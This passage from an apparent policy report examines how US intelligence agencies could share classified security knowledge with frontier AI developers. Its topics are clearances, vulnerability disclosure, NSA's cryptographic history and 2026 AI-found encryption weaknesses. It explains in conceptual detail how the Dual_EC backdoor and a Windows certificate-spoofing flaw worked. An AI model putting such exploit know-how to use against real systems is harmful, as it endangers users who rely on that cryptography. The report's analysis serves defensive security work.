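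| "Move all the controllers to a separate network by Friday." | Probably, but she should first ask the agency whether the order would give the secret away |
| "A foreign state can already break in." | No |
| "Look at the code that handles logins." | No, unless the agency has approved that hint |

Her clearance doesn't give her authority to clear or brief anyone else. The agency that classified the information can authorize further sharing in three ways. It can release a sentence such as "check how your controllers handle login requests". It can have the engineer cleared and briefed, which would take months unless he gets temporary access. If he isn't a US citizen, even limited access wouldn't cover an intelligence report. Or the agency can contact the manufacturer, which usually controls the software and can correct it for every customer.

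Meanwhile, the chief can have much of the work done without giving the secret reason:

1. She agrees with the agency on what she may order and how she may explain it.
2. She orders precautions that make sense against many attacks. The engineer moves the controllers to a separate network, turns off remote functions that nobody needs, and checks the installed firmware against the manufacturer's copy.
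3. The engineer tests whether a computer on the ordinary research network can still reach a controller. He doesn't need to know about the login flaw to do this.
4. The manufacturer corrects the code and sends out an ordinary security update. Its notes don't have to mention the foreign service.

Isolation works fairly well without an explanation because it blocks the route to the whole component. Problems start when someone asks for an exception. For example, a repair team may want one of its servers to stay connected to the controllers so that staff don't have to walk to thousands of machines. The engineer can't tell that this connection would let the attacker back in. The chief can refuse the request, but she can't tell him why, and colleagues who think a rule is pointless often find a way around it.

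An unexplained order can also reveal too much. If the chief comes back from Washington and demands changes to one model of controller by Friday, the engineer may well guess why. An order covering all remote administration would hide the reason better but create more work.

The government usually can't order the company to make the fix either, because NSA's directives don't normally cover a company's research servers. FDD's *U.S. Government and Private Industry Must Prepare for Cyber-Enabled Economic Warfare Escalations* (2019), a report on an exercise with former officials and executives, found that the government would have to create or invoke other powers to make infrastructure companies apply technical fixes immediately. In most cases the agency has to persuade the company, as officials did with the computer makers in 2010.

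### Clearing people without a contract

Executives received one-day access for the Enduring Security Framework's early briefings. That kind of access can help them make decisions about money or priorities, but it doesn't help their engineers.

A more lasting option is for DHS to act as sponsor. CISA (2023) describes a clearance program for experts in infrastructure protection who neither work for a federal agency nor have a contract with one. The U.S. Code provision for such clearances covers owners and operators of critical infrastructure, representatives of industry groups and anyone else the secretary of homeland security selects. AI isn't one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, but the secretary could use the last category to include an AI company's security chief.

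This solves the sponsorship problem for a few people. They can attend a briefing in a government building and ask questions, but they can't take the documents back to a company that isn't approved to store them. They would be in the same position as the chief in the example, and their foreign colleagues would still be excluded.

DHS can also clear the company itself under its Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *DHS CCIPP*, the department then takes on duties much like those of a company's own security officer. This would spare an AI company some administration. But MITRE points out that the approval doesn't count as a facility clearance elsewhere in government. A company that wanted classified defense work would therefore also have to go through DCSA's process.

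Several participants in FDD's exercise wanted the government to vet many more people in advance and activate their clearances in an emergency. That would remove most of the delay for citizens, but it would conflict with the rule against a reserve of cleared employees, at least for people whose clearances come through a defense contract. The rule exists for a good reason, since each additional person who knows a secret could leak it. But a warning is of little use to the engineer if it arrives 197 days before his clearance, and a modest reserve at the few companies that train frontier models would add few people to the roughly 984,000 contractor employees already under continuous vetting.

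### Cleared suppliers and borrowed rooms

A supplier can sometimes use secret information to protect a customer who never receives it. The Internet carriers in the 2011 pilot did this when they filtered traffic to defense contractors. Cloud companies could do more for AI developers, because they control the buildings, the server hardware and much of the network that the models run on. A cleared team at a cloud company could isolate the vulnerable controllers in all the company's data centres, which would make an AI company that rents the servers safer even if none of its own staff had clearances.

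This seems the most practical way around the limit for flaws in hardware. But the supplier usually receives secrets for particular government work, so it would need the agency's permission to use them for commercial customers. It also can't fix what the customer controls, such as researchers' accounts, in-house code and decisions about who may copy the weights. The customer also has to trust protections it can't inspect, though it already has to trust its cloud provider with a good deal.

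Companies can now also borrow secure rooms and computers. A pilot program lets small defense contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a provider's premises and systems, so they don't have to build their own. A Defense Department official told the March meeting that such services could resolve up to 70% of the problems in MITRE's study. This may be optimistic, since access to a secure room doesn't give a company a sponsor or make a foreign engineer eligible for a clearance.

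### Former agency staff

Hiring former agency staff is faster, because they bring their skill with them. Someone who has spent years breaking into foreign networks knows which defences actually slow an attacker down. She can recommend isolating the management controllers on her first day, as any good specialist might, but she can't say that a particular model of controller is vulnerable if she knows it from secret work.

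Former NSA staff can't always tell which parts of their expertise are secret. They must submit books, articles and speeches that draw on their work to the agency for prepublication review. The penalties for skipping review can be severe even if no secret gets out. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book that Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published without review, although the government hadn't claimed that it contained classified information. Nobody can review every office conversation in advance, so former staff have to judge for themselves what they may say. A cautious person will probably withhold some harmless and useful information.

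Paul Nakasone led NSA until February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee that June. He can tell the other directors how states choose their targets, what a serious defence costs and whom to call in the government. OpenAI doesn't appear to have received secrets through him. In September 2024 Kristina Walter of NSA's Collaboration Center told The Washington Times that her team had had no contact with him "in his capacity on the board."

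A few former NSA engineers who work with the company's staff every day would probably do more to protect model weights than a famous board member. A director doesn't do hands-on security work, but can help get the engineers the money and authority they need.

Former officials don't keep their access to secrets automatically either. They need a current reason for it and a sponsor, and politics can interfere. At the March 2026 meeting, an industry representative complained that companies still had no guidance on executive orders issued since January 2025 on removing clearances from former senior intelligence officials who sit on company boards. A company that hires a former official for access to secrets may lose that access, though it keeps the official's experience.

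## How the agency's mission limits what it shares

NSA may withhold knowledge that it could release or give to someone it knows with a clearance. The agency has little legal obligation to protect an ordinary company, and many of its foreign targets run the same products as American users, so reporting a flaw can make it lose access to those targets' systems.

### Secret systems for NSA, civilian ones for NIST

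In 1984 President Reagan signed a directive that briefly expanded NSA's mission to include helping protect "sensitive" unclassified information. A 1986 policy defined "sensitive" so broadly that it could cover economic or agricultural data, and officials visited commercial database companies to ask who was using their databases. The companies and many members of Congress didn't want a spy agency involved in civilian computing.

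Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which made the agency now called NIST responsible for security standards on unclassified federal systems and gave NSA an advisory role. In July 1990 President George H. W. Bush replaced Reagan's directive with National Security Directive 42, which limits NSA's responsibility to national security systems and makes NSA's director the National Manager for those systems. Laws passed in 2002 and 2014 replaced the 1987 act but kept this division of responsibility.

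The legal definition of a national security system excludes systems used for routine administration, so even a military payroll system normally falls outside it. If an intelligence agency runs an AI company's model on a classified network, NSA sets the security rules for that network but not for the data centre where the company trained the model. The same weights are in both places, so a thief would presumably try the less protected place.

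NSA's role has since grown, mostly through voluntary arrangements such as sharing classified attack data and providing services through the Collaboration Center. A January 2022 memorandum let the National Manager issue binding directives, but only to agencies that run national security systems. The December 2025 defense law requires NSA to write guidance on AI theft. None of these measures lets NSA order a company to secure its research network or requires NSA to help a company that asks.

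### How the government decides whether to report a flaw

A US agency that discovers a software flaw the vendor doesn't know about is supposed to submit the flaw to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published the rules for this process in November 2017.

1. The agency that found the flaw sends it to the secretariat, which is NSA, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
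2. NSA informs the other members within one business day. They have five business days to say whether the flaw concerns them and whether they agree.
3. If they disagree, they have seven business days to reach a consensus. Otherwise the question goes to a review board, which can decide by majority vote. The board includes the Commerce, Treasury, State, Energy, Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments, the CIA, and the offices that oversee intelligence and the budget.
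4. If the board chooses disclosure, the vendor should normally hear within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

The rules list many questions for the members to consider but don't say how much weight each should get. The main ones come down to the following:

| Question | Reason to disclose | Reason to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses the product? | US agencies, companies and infrastructure depend on it | Mostly foreign targets use it |
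| Will others find the flaw? | A competent attacker could find it | Finding it takes rare skill or access |
| Would disclosure lead to a fix? | The vendor can fix it and customers will install the fix | Few would install it, so the news would mainly teach attackers |
| What is it worth to spies or police? | They have other ways to get the same information | It is the only way into an important target |
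| What if the secret came out? | Companies or allies would be angry that the government had kept it | Disclosure would reveal a source or method |

The rules favour disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) nevertheless describes the process as tilted toward secrecy. NSA's position gives this view some support. The agency runs the secretariat, takes part in decisions through the Defense Department, and has much of the expertise needed to judge how hard a flaw is to find. Outsiders can't check whether it uses that influence to keep flaws secret.

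The process also has exceptions. An agency that buys a hacking tool may have agreed not to reveal how it works. In 2016, for example, the FBI paid an outside party to unlock the iPhone of a gunman from the San Bernardino shooting. The bureau then said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details.

The government has published very few numbers. It reported disclosing 39 flaws to vendors or the public in 2023, which appears to be the latest yearly figure available. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws that the board had previously kept and then reconsidered, so the annual review has some effect. The public version of the report omits how many flaws the government kept, so outsiders can't calculate what share it disclosed. NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its own review, but it didn't say how long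 it had used them first.

### EternalBlue and the Windows certificate flaw

EternalBlue was an NSA program that exploited a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network. It sent malformed messages that caused Windows to write data outside the memory set aside for it, which let the attacker run code with full control of the computer. The attacker needed no password, and nobody had to click on anything. Former officials told the Washington Post that NSA used the tool for more than five years and got very valuable intelligence from it.

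A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained some of NSA's tools and began releasing them in August 2016. NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited. Microsoft fixed it in March 2017, and the group published EternalBlue a month later. In May, North Korean hackers used it in WannaCry, a program that spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. In June, Russian military intelligence used it in NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide by a White House estimate. Disclosing the flaw five years earlier would have given victims much longer to update or replace their machines, though it wouldn't have saved everyone, since many hadn't installed Microsoft's fix when the attacks came.

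A flaw also becomes riskier to keep as time passes, because someone else may find it. If outsiders have a probability *r* of finding it in any one year, the probability that they find it within *n* years is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart estimated that others rediscover about 5.7% of the flaws in one private collection each year, which gives a 25% chance of rediscovery over five years. Another 2017 study, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, estimated 15% to 20% a year. Even 15% a year gives a 56% chance over five years. These figures leave out theft, which is how others obtained EternalBlue.

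In January 2020 NSA made the opposite choice with a serious flaw in how Windows 10 checked certificates, the digital documents that prove who runs a website or made a program. Some certificates use elliptic-curve cryptography. The owner picks a secret number *d* and multiplies a standard starting point *G* on the curve by it to get a public key, the point *K*:

K = d · G

Multiplying *G* by the secret number *d* to get *K* is easy, but working back from *K* and *G* to *d* is supposed to be impossible in practice. Windows recognized a trusted authority by comparing *K* with a stored copy, but it didn't check that the certificate used the standard *G*. An attacker could therefore make a certificate with the authority's real *K*, declare *K* as the starting point in place of *G*, and use 1 as the secret number. Since 1 · *K* = *K*, the certificate looked valid. The attacker could then sign malware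 so that it appeared to come from a trusted company.

NSA reported the flaw to Microsoft and, for the first time, let the company credit it publicly. Microsoft said it had seen no attacks using the flaw. NSA's decision to report it is fairly easy to understand, since US agencies relied on Windows 10 and outsiders wrote working exploits within about a day of learning of the flaw. The decision is weaker evidence of what NSA would do with a flaw that gave it better access to foreign targets and was harder for others to find.

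### How a hidden key in Dual_EC_DRBG would work

Companies may forgive an agency for keeping quiet about a flaw somebody else created, but they have more reason to worry if the agency puts flaws into the standards it recommends. They suspect NSA of this mainly because of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NSA promoted and NIST included in a 2006 standard. Encryption programs use such generators to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can usually read the messages.

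Dual_EC uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a standard elliptic curve called P-256. It keeps a secret number *s*, its "state", and each round has two steps:

1. Multiply *P* by *s*. The horizontal coordinate of the resulting point becomes the new state, *t*.
2. Multiply *Q* by *t*. The horizontal coordinate of this point, without its first 16 bits, is the output.

An outsider who sees the output can't work back to *t*. But suppose the person who chose the points first picked a secret number *e* and set P = e · Q. This person sees one output and tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. One of them gives the full point t · Q. Multiplying it by *e* gives:

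e · (t · Q) = t · (e · Q) = t · P

The horizontal coordinate of t · P is the generator's next state. The person can use it to calculate every later output, and can find which of the 65,536 guesses was correct by comparing the first calculated output with the real one. An ordinary computer can do this quickly.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the possibility in 2007. They didn't accuse anyone, because they couldn't tell whether whoever had supplied the points knew such an *e*. In September 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to report that NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST advised against using the generator that month and later removed it from the standard. In December, Reuters reported that NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million under a contract that made Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA Security denied knowingly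 weakening its products.

Nobody outside the agency has shown that NSA knows *e*, but the circumstantial case is strong. A designer with nothing to hide could have derived both points from a public text by a published method, and the generator was much slower than its rivals. If NSA did build a backdoor for itself, others were able to exploit the same design. In 2015 Juniper, a maker of network equipment, found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Intruders had replaced *Q* in 2012, presumably with a point whose hidden number they knew, and could then decrypt customers' traffic.

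### Simon and Speck at ISO

In 2013, the year of the Snowden leaks, NSA published two ciphers for small devices such as sensors and radio tags. Simon works best in custom chips and Speck in software. Both are simple and fast, and neither contains large tables of unexplained numbers like those in DES. NSA asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt both ciphers.

Experts from several allied countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, objected. Some feared that NSA knew how to break the ciphers, and several cited Dual_EC. They also complained that the agency had given little explanation of why the design was secure. NSA released more of its reasoning in 2017 and withdrew the smallest versions, but Tomer Ashur, an academic in the Belgian delegation, said its answers to technical questions were still incomplete. In April 2018 the ISO committee dropped both ciphers.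 A different ISO committee adopted them for radio tags later that year.

Google had planned to use Speck to encrypt storage on cheap Android phones, and Linux had just added support for it. After the ISO decision and public criticism, Google developed an alternative and Linux removed Speck. Linux had accepted SELinux, NSA's access-control system, 15 years earlier. Anyone can read an access-control rule and see what it forbids, but a cipher may have a weakness that only its designer knows how to find.

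No one has published a practical attack on the full versions of either cipher. The critics may therefore have rejected a good design because of Dual_EC, and companies that had nothing to do with Dual_EC went without a cipher they could have used.

In 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended moving NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency. Obama didn't do so. NSA merged its defenders and spies more closely in 2016, then set up the Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019. A separate agency would be easier to trust, but it might know less, since NSA's defenders learn much of what they know from colleagues who break into systems.

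### Where the disputed curve seeds came from

The long-standing suspicion that NSA chose elliptic curves with a secret weakness for a US standard has turned out to be probably mistaken. The agency supplied the curves, including P-256, in the late 1990s, and the standard was adopted in 2000. NSA generated each curve from a 160-bit "seed", a number that a public formula turns into part of the curve's equation. Outsiders could check the formula but didn't know where the seeds came from. NSA could in theory have tried a huge number of seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about.

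An NSA employee had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, and people spent years trying to guess the phrase. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographic engineer, announced a bounty for the answer. On 16 October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its internal models had solved the puzzle in under half an hour. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda reproduced the result and described it in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*.

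This result makes deliberate selection much less plausible, because a clock provides few seeds to choose from. If the clock counts seconds and nothing else affects the starting point, a year offers about 31.5 million seeds, compared with 2¹⁶⁰ for somebody who can choose freely. NSA could have ended the suspicion long ago by keeping better records and publishing them. But the result doesn't show that the curves are strong, because an honestly chosen curve is still weak if the mathematics behind all curves of its size is weak. That possibility became urgent less than seven weeks later.

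### AI companies report weaknesses to the government

Most of the knowledge in the earlier cases started inside an agency. In 2026, AI companies made defensive discoveries of their own and took them to NSA, which then tried to limit who could do more of that work.

The companies were still publishing such research in the summer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted the next day by Willison (2026), welcomed the timing because the world was already replacing its old public-key algorithms, and it was better to learn now which of the new ones would fail.

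Private talks with the government had also begun by then. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told NSA and the government's civilian AI testing center that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. In a more definite joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers at each company, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both accounts can be true if the weaknesses reduce the computing power an attack needs, but not enough to make it feasible.

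On 2 December, sooner than even the companies had expected, NSA publicly told owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum (quantum-resistant) cryptography. But its joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office played down the immediate danger. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call the same day. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Edoardo Persichetti, who researches mathematical cryptography, as saying that such a warning from NSA was "quite rare".

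The agencies didn't name the weakened algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that NSA told operators to find and remove several methods widely used for websites, software signing and cryptocurrencies, but didn't say that anyone has broken them. NSA suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from this guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a quantum attack would be a serious threat only if somebody were close to building the necessary machine.

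Soghoian reports that a source told Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, that P-256 was "broken", but cryptographers use that word even for attacks that are too slow to carry out. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that took 2¹⁰⁰ steps would count as a break, yet a machine that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish it. The same machine would finish a 2⁸⁰-step attack in two weeks. Nothing public shows how many steps the new attack takes, as *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) acknowledges despite its title.

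### A warning shaped by NSA's remit

The split between NSA and NIST affected who got useful advice. NSA wrote for owners of national security systems, where none of the suspect methods were approved anyway. Ordinary users of websites, messaging apps and cryptocurrencies were the most exposed, and NIST sets many of the standards they rely on. Soghoian points out that NIST issued only one short statement, late on 3 December. In it, NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised an earlier date for retiring the old ones, but named no algorithms and didn't clearly address the private discoveries.

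Outsiders had to guess from an NSA document written for a different audience. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and that people should assume RSA and elliptic curves were both affected. Valsorda thought RSA might be fine for now. Bitcoin fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that by Saturday a US official was offering assurances that people didn't need to hoard food.

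Some wondered whether NSA had already known about the weakness. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, notes that NSA dropped P-256 from its approved list in 2015. The change was odd because NSA kept 3,072-bit RSA, which was about as strong by the usual estimates. But NSA wanted one list for everything up to Top Secret, and P-256 had never been approved for that level. Many existing systems also depended on RSA. Wang's theory is speculation, and nobody has produced evidence that NSA had an attack.

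If it did, the process for disclosing flaws might not have helped. Soghoian thinks that process probably doesn't apply to attacks on the mathematics of encryption. The 2017 rules mention flaws in cryptographic functions that NSA has approved, but the finder must report such a flaw to NSA, which then submits it to the process. P-256 was no longer on NSA's approved list after 2015, so it is doubtful that anyone outside the intelligence agencies would have had a say.

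### Who paused, and when

On 30 November The Information reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography. He warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to an extract quoted by int08h. Three days later the New York Times reported that NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

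On 6 December, Reuters cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at NSA's request (carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One source said that Anthropic had been holding back since October, and both said that Google's work nearly stopped in November. VandeHei agrees that the government asked the companies to pause but says it is unclear whether all of them did.

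The companies don't mention a pause in their joint statement. They say they have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and added safeguards so that the models won't help develop new attacks. They also say they test models' cryptographic abilities before release, which is hard to reconcile with a complete stop. Anthropic published research on 30 November about attacking lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, although it may have finished that work before October. The companies most likely stopped or slowed the search for new attacks but continued some testing. The accounts are much more consistent about NSA's request than about what each company did in response.

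### Clearances and a first look at findings

According to the Reuters sources, NSA has shown the companies proposed rules that go beyond a pause. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, companies would limit customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption, and NSA would see any important result first. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

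NSA has no obvious legal basis for controlling private mathematical research. Directive 42 doesn't give it that power, and the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The government could impose conditions through contracts or export rules, or Congress could pass a law. For now, NSA seems to depend on the companies' consent. They have good reason to give it, because they need the government's goodwill on matters such as the testing of unreleased models.

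NSA has tried something similar before. In 1978 the government, at NSA's urging, put a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and lifted it after protests. In 1981 a group of academics and officials agreed on a voluntary system in which researchers could send cryptography papers to NSA before publication and were free to ignore its advice. Few papers caused trouble, and the system gradually fell out of use. The proposed rules would reach further, because most work of this kind now depends on models that a handful of companies control.

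The case for restrictions is that an attack on widely used encryption could do enormous damage before people can replace that encryption. A June 2026 order gave federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems, and Anthropic and OpenAI now aim to convert their own in the first half of 2027. A pause gives everyone more time and leaves less for a foreign spy to steal. VandeHei lists such theft among the officials' fears. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when". He gains from good relations with the government, but his point is reasonable.

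Soghoian replies that other countries will do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser makes much the same argument, and the two companies cite her in their joint statement, although her argument counts against the reported pause. One Reuters source says the pause has already set Anthropic back almost two months, and by some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If those figures are right and Chinese researchers kept working, the companies have given up a large part of their lead in this area. A pause also can't protect messages that an adversary has already recorded.

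The rules could exclude some of the people best able to help. The other source told Reuters that foreign cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. Soghoian writes that outside experts who know the details appear to be sworn to secrecy, so they can't correct the rumours.

The first look is the most contentious proposal because NSA has both a defensive and an offensive role. An agency that learns of every new attack before anyone else can warn the public or use the attack against foreign targets. In *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026), Soghoian says of NSA, "You never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots." Defense seems to have prevailed in this episode, since NSA quickly issued a public warning. But two competing companies had found the weaknesses independently, and others would probably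 have followed, so keeping them secret would soon have had little value.

Giving NSA a first look would be easier to defend if there were a deadline for warning the public and NIST were informed at the same time. This wouldn't be a great change, since the companies already reported their progress to the civilian testing center as well as to NSA. What the companies get in return also matters. So far the public record shows consultation on what to disclose and when, but no sign that NSA shared any of its own knowledge with them.

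## What frontier AI companies have been offered and what could reach them

In the talks about cryptography, the AI companies gave NSA information and, by most accounts, slowed their own research. They had been asking the government for help since early 2025. By June 2026 the government had offered much of what they wanted, though most of the offers committed it to little.

### What the companies asked for

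Early in 2025 the White House invited comments on a planned national AI strategy. In its response, Anthropic (2025) asked for faster security clearances for industry staff, and for classified and unclassified channels through which AI companies and intelligence agencies could warn each other about attacks and about foreign misuse of models. It also wanted NIST to write security standards for the clusters of chips that train and run models, and for hardware that keeps weights encrypted while a chip is using them. Anthropic argued that theft of model weights would undermine US export controls, which deny China the most advanced chips, because the thief would get a model trained on those chips.

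A week later Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI, asked the government for "tools and classified threat intelligence" against dangers such as Chinese economic espionage. OpenAI offered to cooperate voluntarily with federal testing in return for protection from state AI laws. It also asked for faster facility clearances, which it said "can take a year or longer". It wanted the clearances to build custom models for national security agencies, not to protect its own weights.

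OpenAI later proposed a "Classified Stargate", according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Pushes White House For Major Energy Buildout*. Private investors would pay for data centres that the government would accredit for classified AI work. This would at least bring government inspectors into buildings designed for large AI models.

Neither company's 2025 list included an attack on its own systems by NSA's testers. Perhaps the companies thought it was too much to ask, or didn't want an intelligence agency inside their networks.

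### The Action Plan of July 2025

In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, the item "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations" calls on defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies to work with leading developers against hackers and disloyal insiders, but it sets no deadline and doesn't specify any service. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan and said many of its recommendations reflected the company's own submission.

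The plan was more specific about sharing warnings, recommending that DHS set up an information sharing and analysis center for AI, whose members would tell each other about attacks. Cybersecurity Dive quotes its purpose as sharing intelligence "across U.S. critical infrastructure". AI isn't one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, so the center seems designed more for hospitals and power companies that use AI than for the companies that train it. DHS's cybersecurity agency, CISA, also had fewer people for such work. By June 2026 it had lost about a third of its staff within a year, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government.

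The plan also called for standards for highly secure AI data centres for military and intelligence use. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) replied that private AI companies need such protections too. IST had convened the group drafting the SL5 standard, so it had a stake in this, but it was right about this gap in the plan.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals mainly with models that are good at hacking, though it also mentions protecting American technology from theft. It gave agencies until 1 August to develop classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models exceed the threshold and count as "covered frontier models".

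The order also called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers can ask whether a model they are still building would be covered. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. In August, NSA's deputy director discussed the program without confirming that it was fully running, and Defense One reported that the program wouldn't include models whose weights anyone can download.

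| Part of the order | What the government receives | What a company receives |
|---|---|---|
| Classified tests | Knowledge of how well a model can hack | The results, "as appropriate" |
| Early access | Up to 30 days with an unreleased model | Safeguards for its secrets and intellectual property |
| Trusted partners | A say in who gets the model early | Officials' views on whom to trust |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Industry's help in finding flaws | Warnings and patches for software it uses |

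The words "as appropriate" let the agencies decide how much to tell a developer. Wilson Sonsini warns that companies may learn little about how the government judged their models, have no guaranteed date for an answer, and have little chance of contesting a decision. Even a complete report would be of limited use against theft, because it would describe what the model can do to other people's computers, not how someone could break into the developer's. It could still help a company decide when a model needs stronger protection, since thieves have more reason to steal a model that is good at hacking.

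Early access could create a new risk. Defense One points out that "access" can mean using a model through the company's own service or running it inside a government system. Using the company's service leaves the weights where they are, but a government system may hold another copy that needs protection. The order calls for "appropriate" cybersecurity and protection against insiders but doesn't specify a level.

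The clearinghouse, which the Treasury leads in consultation with NSA and CISA, offers more direct help with defence. It coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and helps distribute patches. AI companies can use these patches because they run much of the same software as everyone else. But the order doesn't require NSA to hand over flaws it has decided to keep for spying.

Companies may join for reasons other than the benefits in the table. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the government can apply pressure through purchasing, research funding, classified work and export controls. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* suggests that early participants could gain credibility with national security agencies. A company might get useful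 warnings through contact with those agencies, but the order doesn't promise any.

### The partnership directive

Three days later President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which comes much closer to what the companies had requested. It gave the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and NSA's director until 3 October to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the most advanced AI. NSA was to work through its AI Security Center. The partnerships may include:

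- threat intelligence
- joint AI red-team exercises
- help with vetting staff
- joint security research that companies can't do alone
- better physical and computer security for data centres
- technical support like that given to defense suppliers

This relaxes the limit set by NSA's mission, since it gives the agency a task that covers companies' own technology, whether or not they supply the Defense Department. It does less about the other two limits, because the section on partnerships doesn't mention declassification or faster clearances.

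The wording also makes each form of help optional, since the agencies "shall" develop partnerships that "may" include it. The work depends on available funding, and no company can sue to demand it. The agencies don't have to publish anything about the partnerships, so outsiders may not know whether a company is receiving all of this help or none of it.

The directive also calls for basic security practices for AI in national security agencies and for methods of testing high-security AI systems. Companies may be able to copy these if they are published, but officials must review both first. Horizon, citing press reports, says that NSA's AI Security Center is also contributing to a study of how to run leading commercial models on the most highly classified systems. Agencies that do this have to protect a company's weights on their own networks, a problem similar to the one the company faces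 on its own. NSA doesn't currently offer a capability package for model weights, and a releasable version of this work would be the closest thing to one.

Companies that already sell to the military are better placed to get help through existing programs. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the directive says eight leading AI companies agreed in May to put their products on the Defense Department's classified networks.

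### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had restricted some military uses of its models, notably mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted it to relax the restrictions, and Anthropic declined. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep its products out of defense work. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. In August 2026, Defense One described the dispute as ongoing.

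The June directive appears to respond to this case. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can switch off, degrade or change an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis, as summarized by Fudan University, connects this clause directly to Anthropic. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year, for reasons that include sharing threat intelligence.

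A company in Anthropic's position could therefore lose its contracts and still receive warnings, since the new partnerships require only that it be willing.

NSA has continued to work with Anthropic. According to Defense One, which cites the New York Times, the agency obtained exceptions and has experimented with versions of the Mythos model. Officials said the agency was testing the defences of US military networks and the model's ability to find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported an interruption in access in June, during the separate export-control dispute. The administration later lifted those restrictions.

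NSA has a practical reason to want Anthropic's weights protected, whatever the Pentagon thinks of the company. But any company that expects to need government help with SL5 must now consider what might happen if it refuses a military request.

### Six protections and what stands in their way

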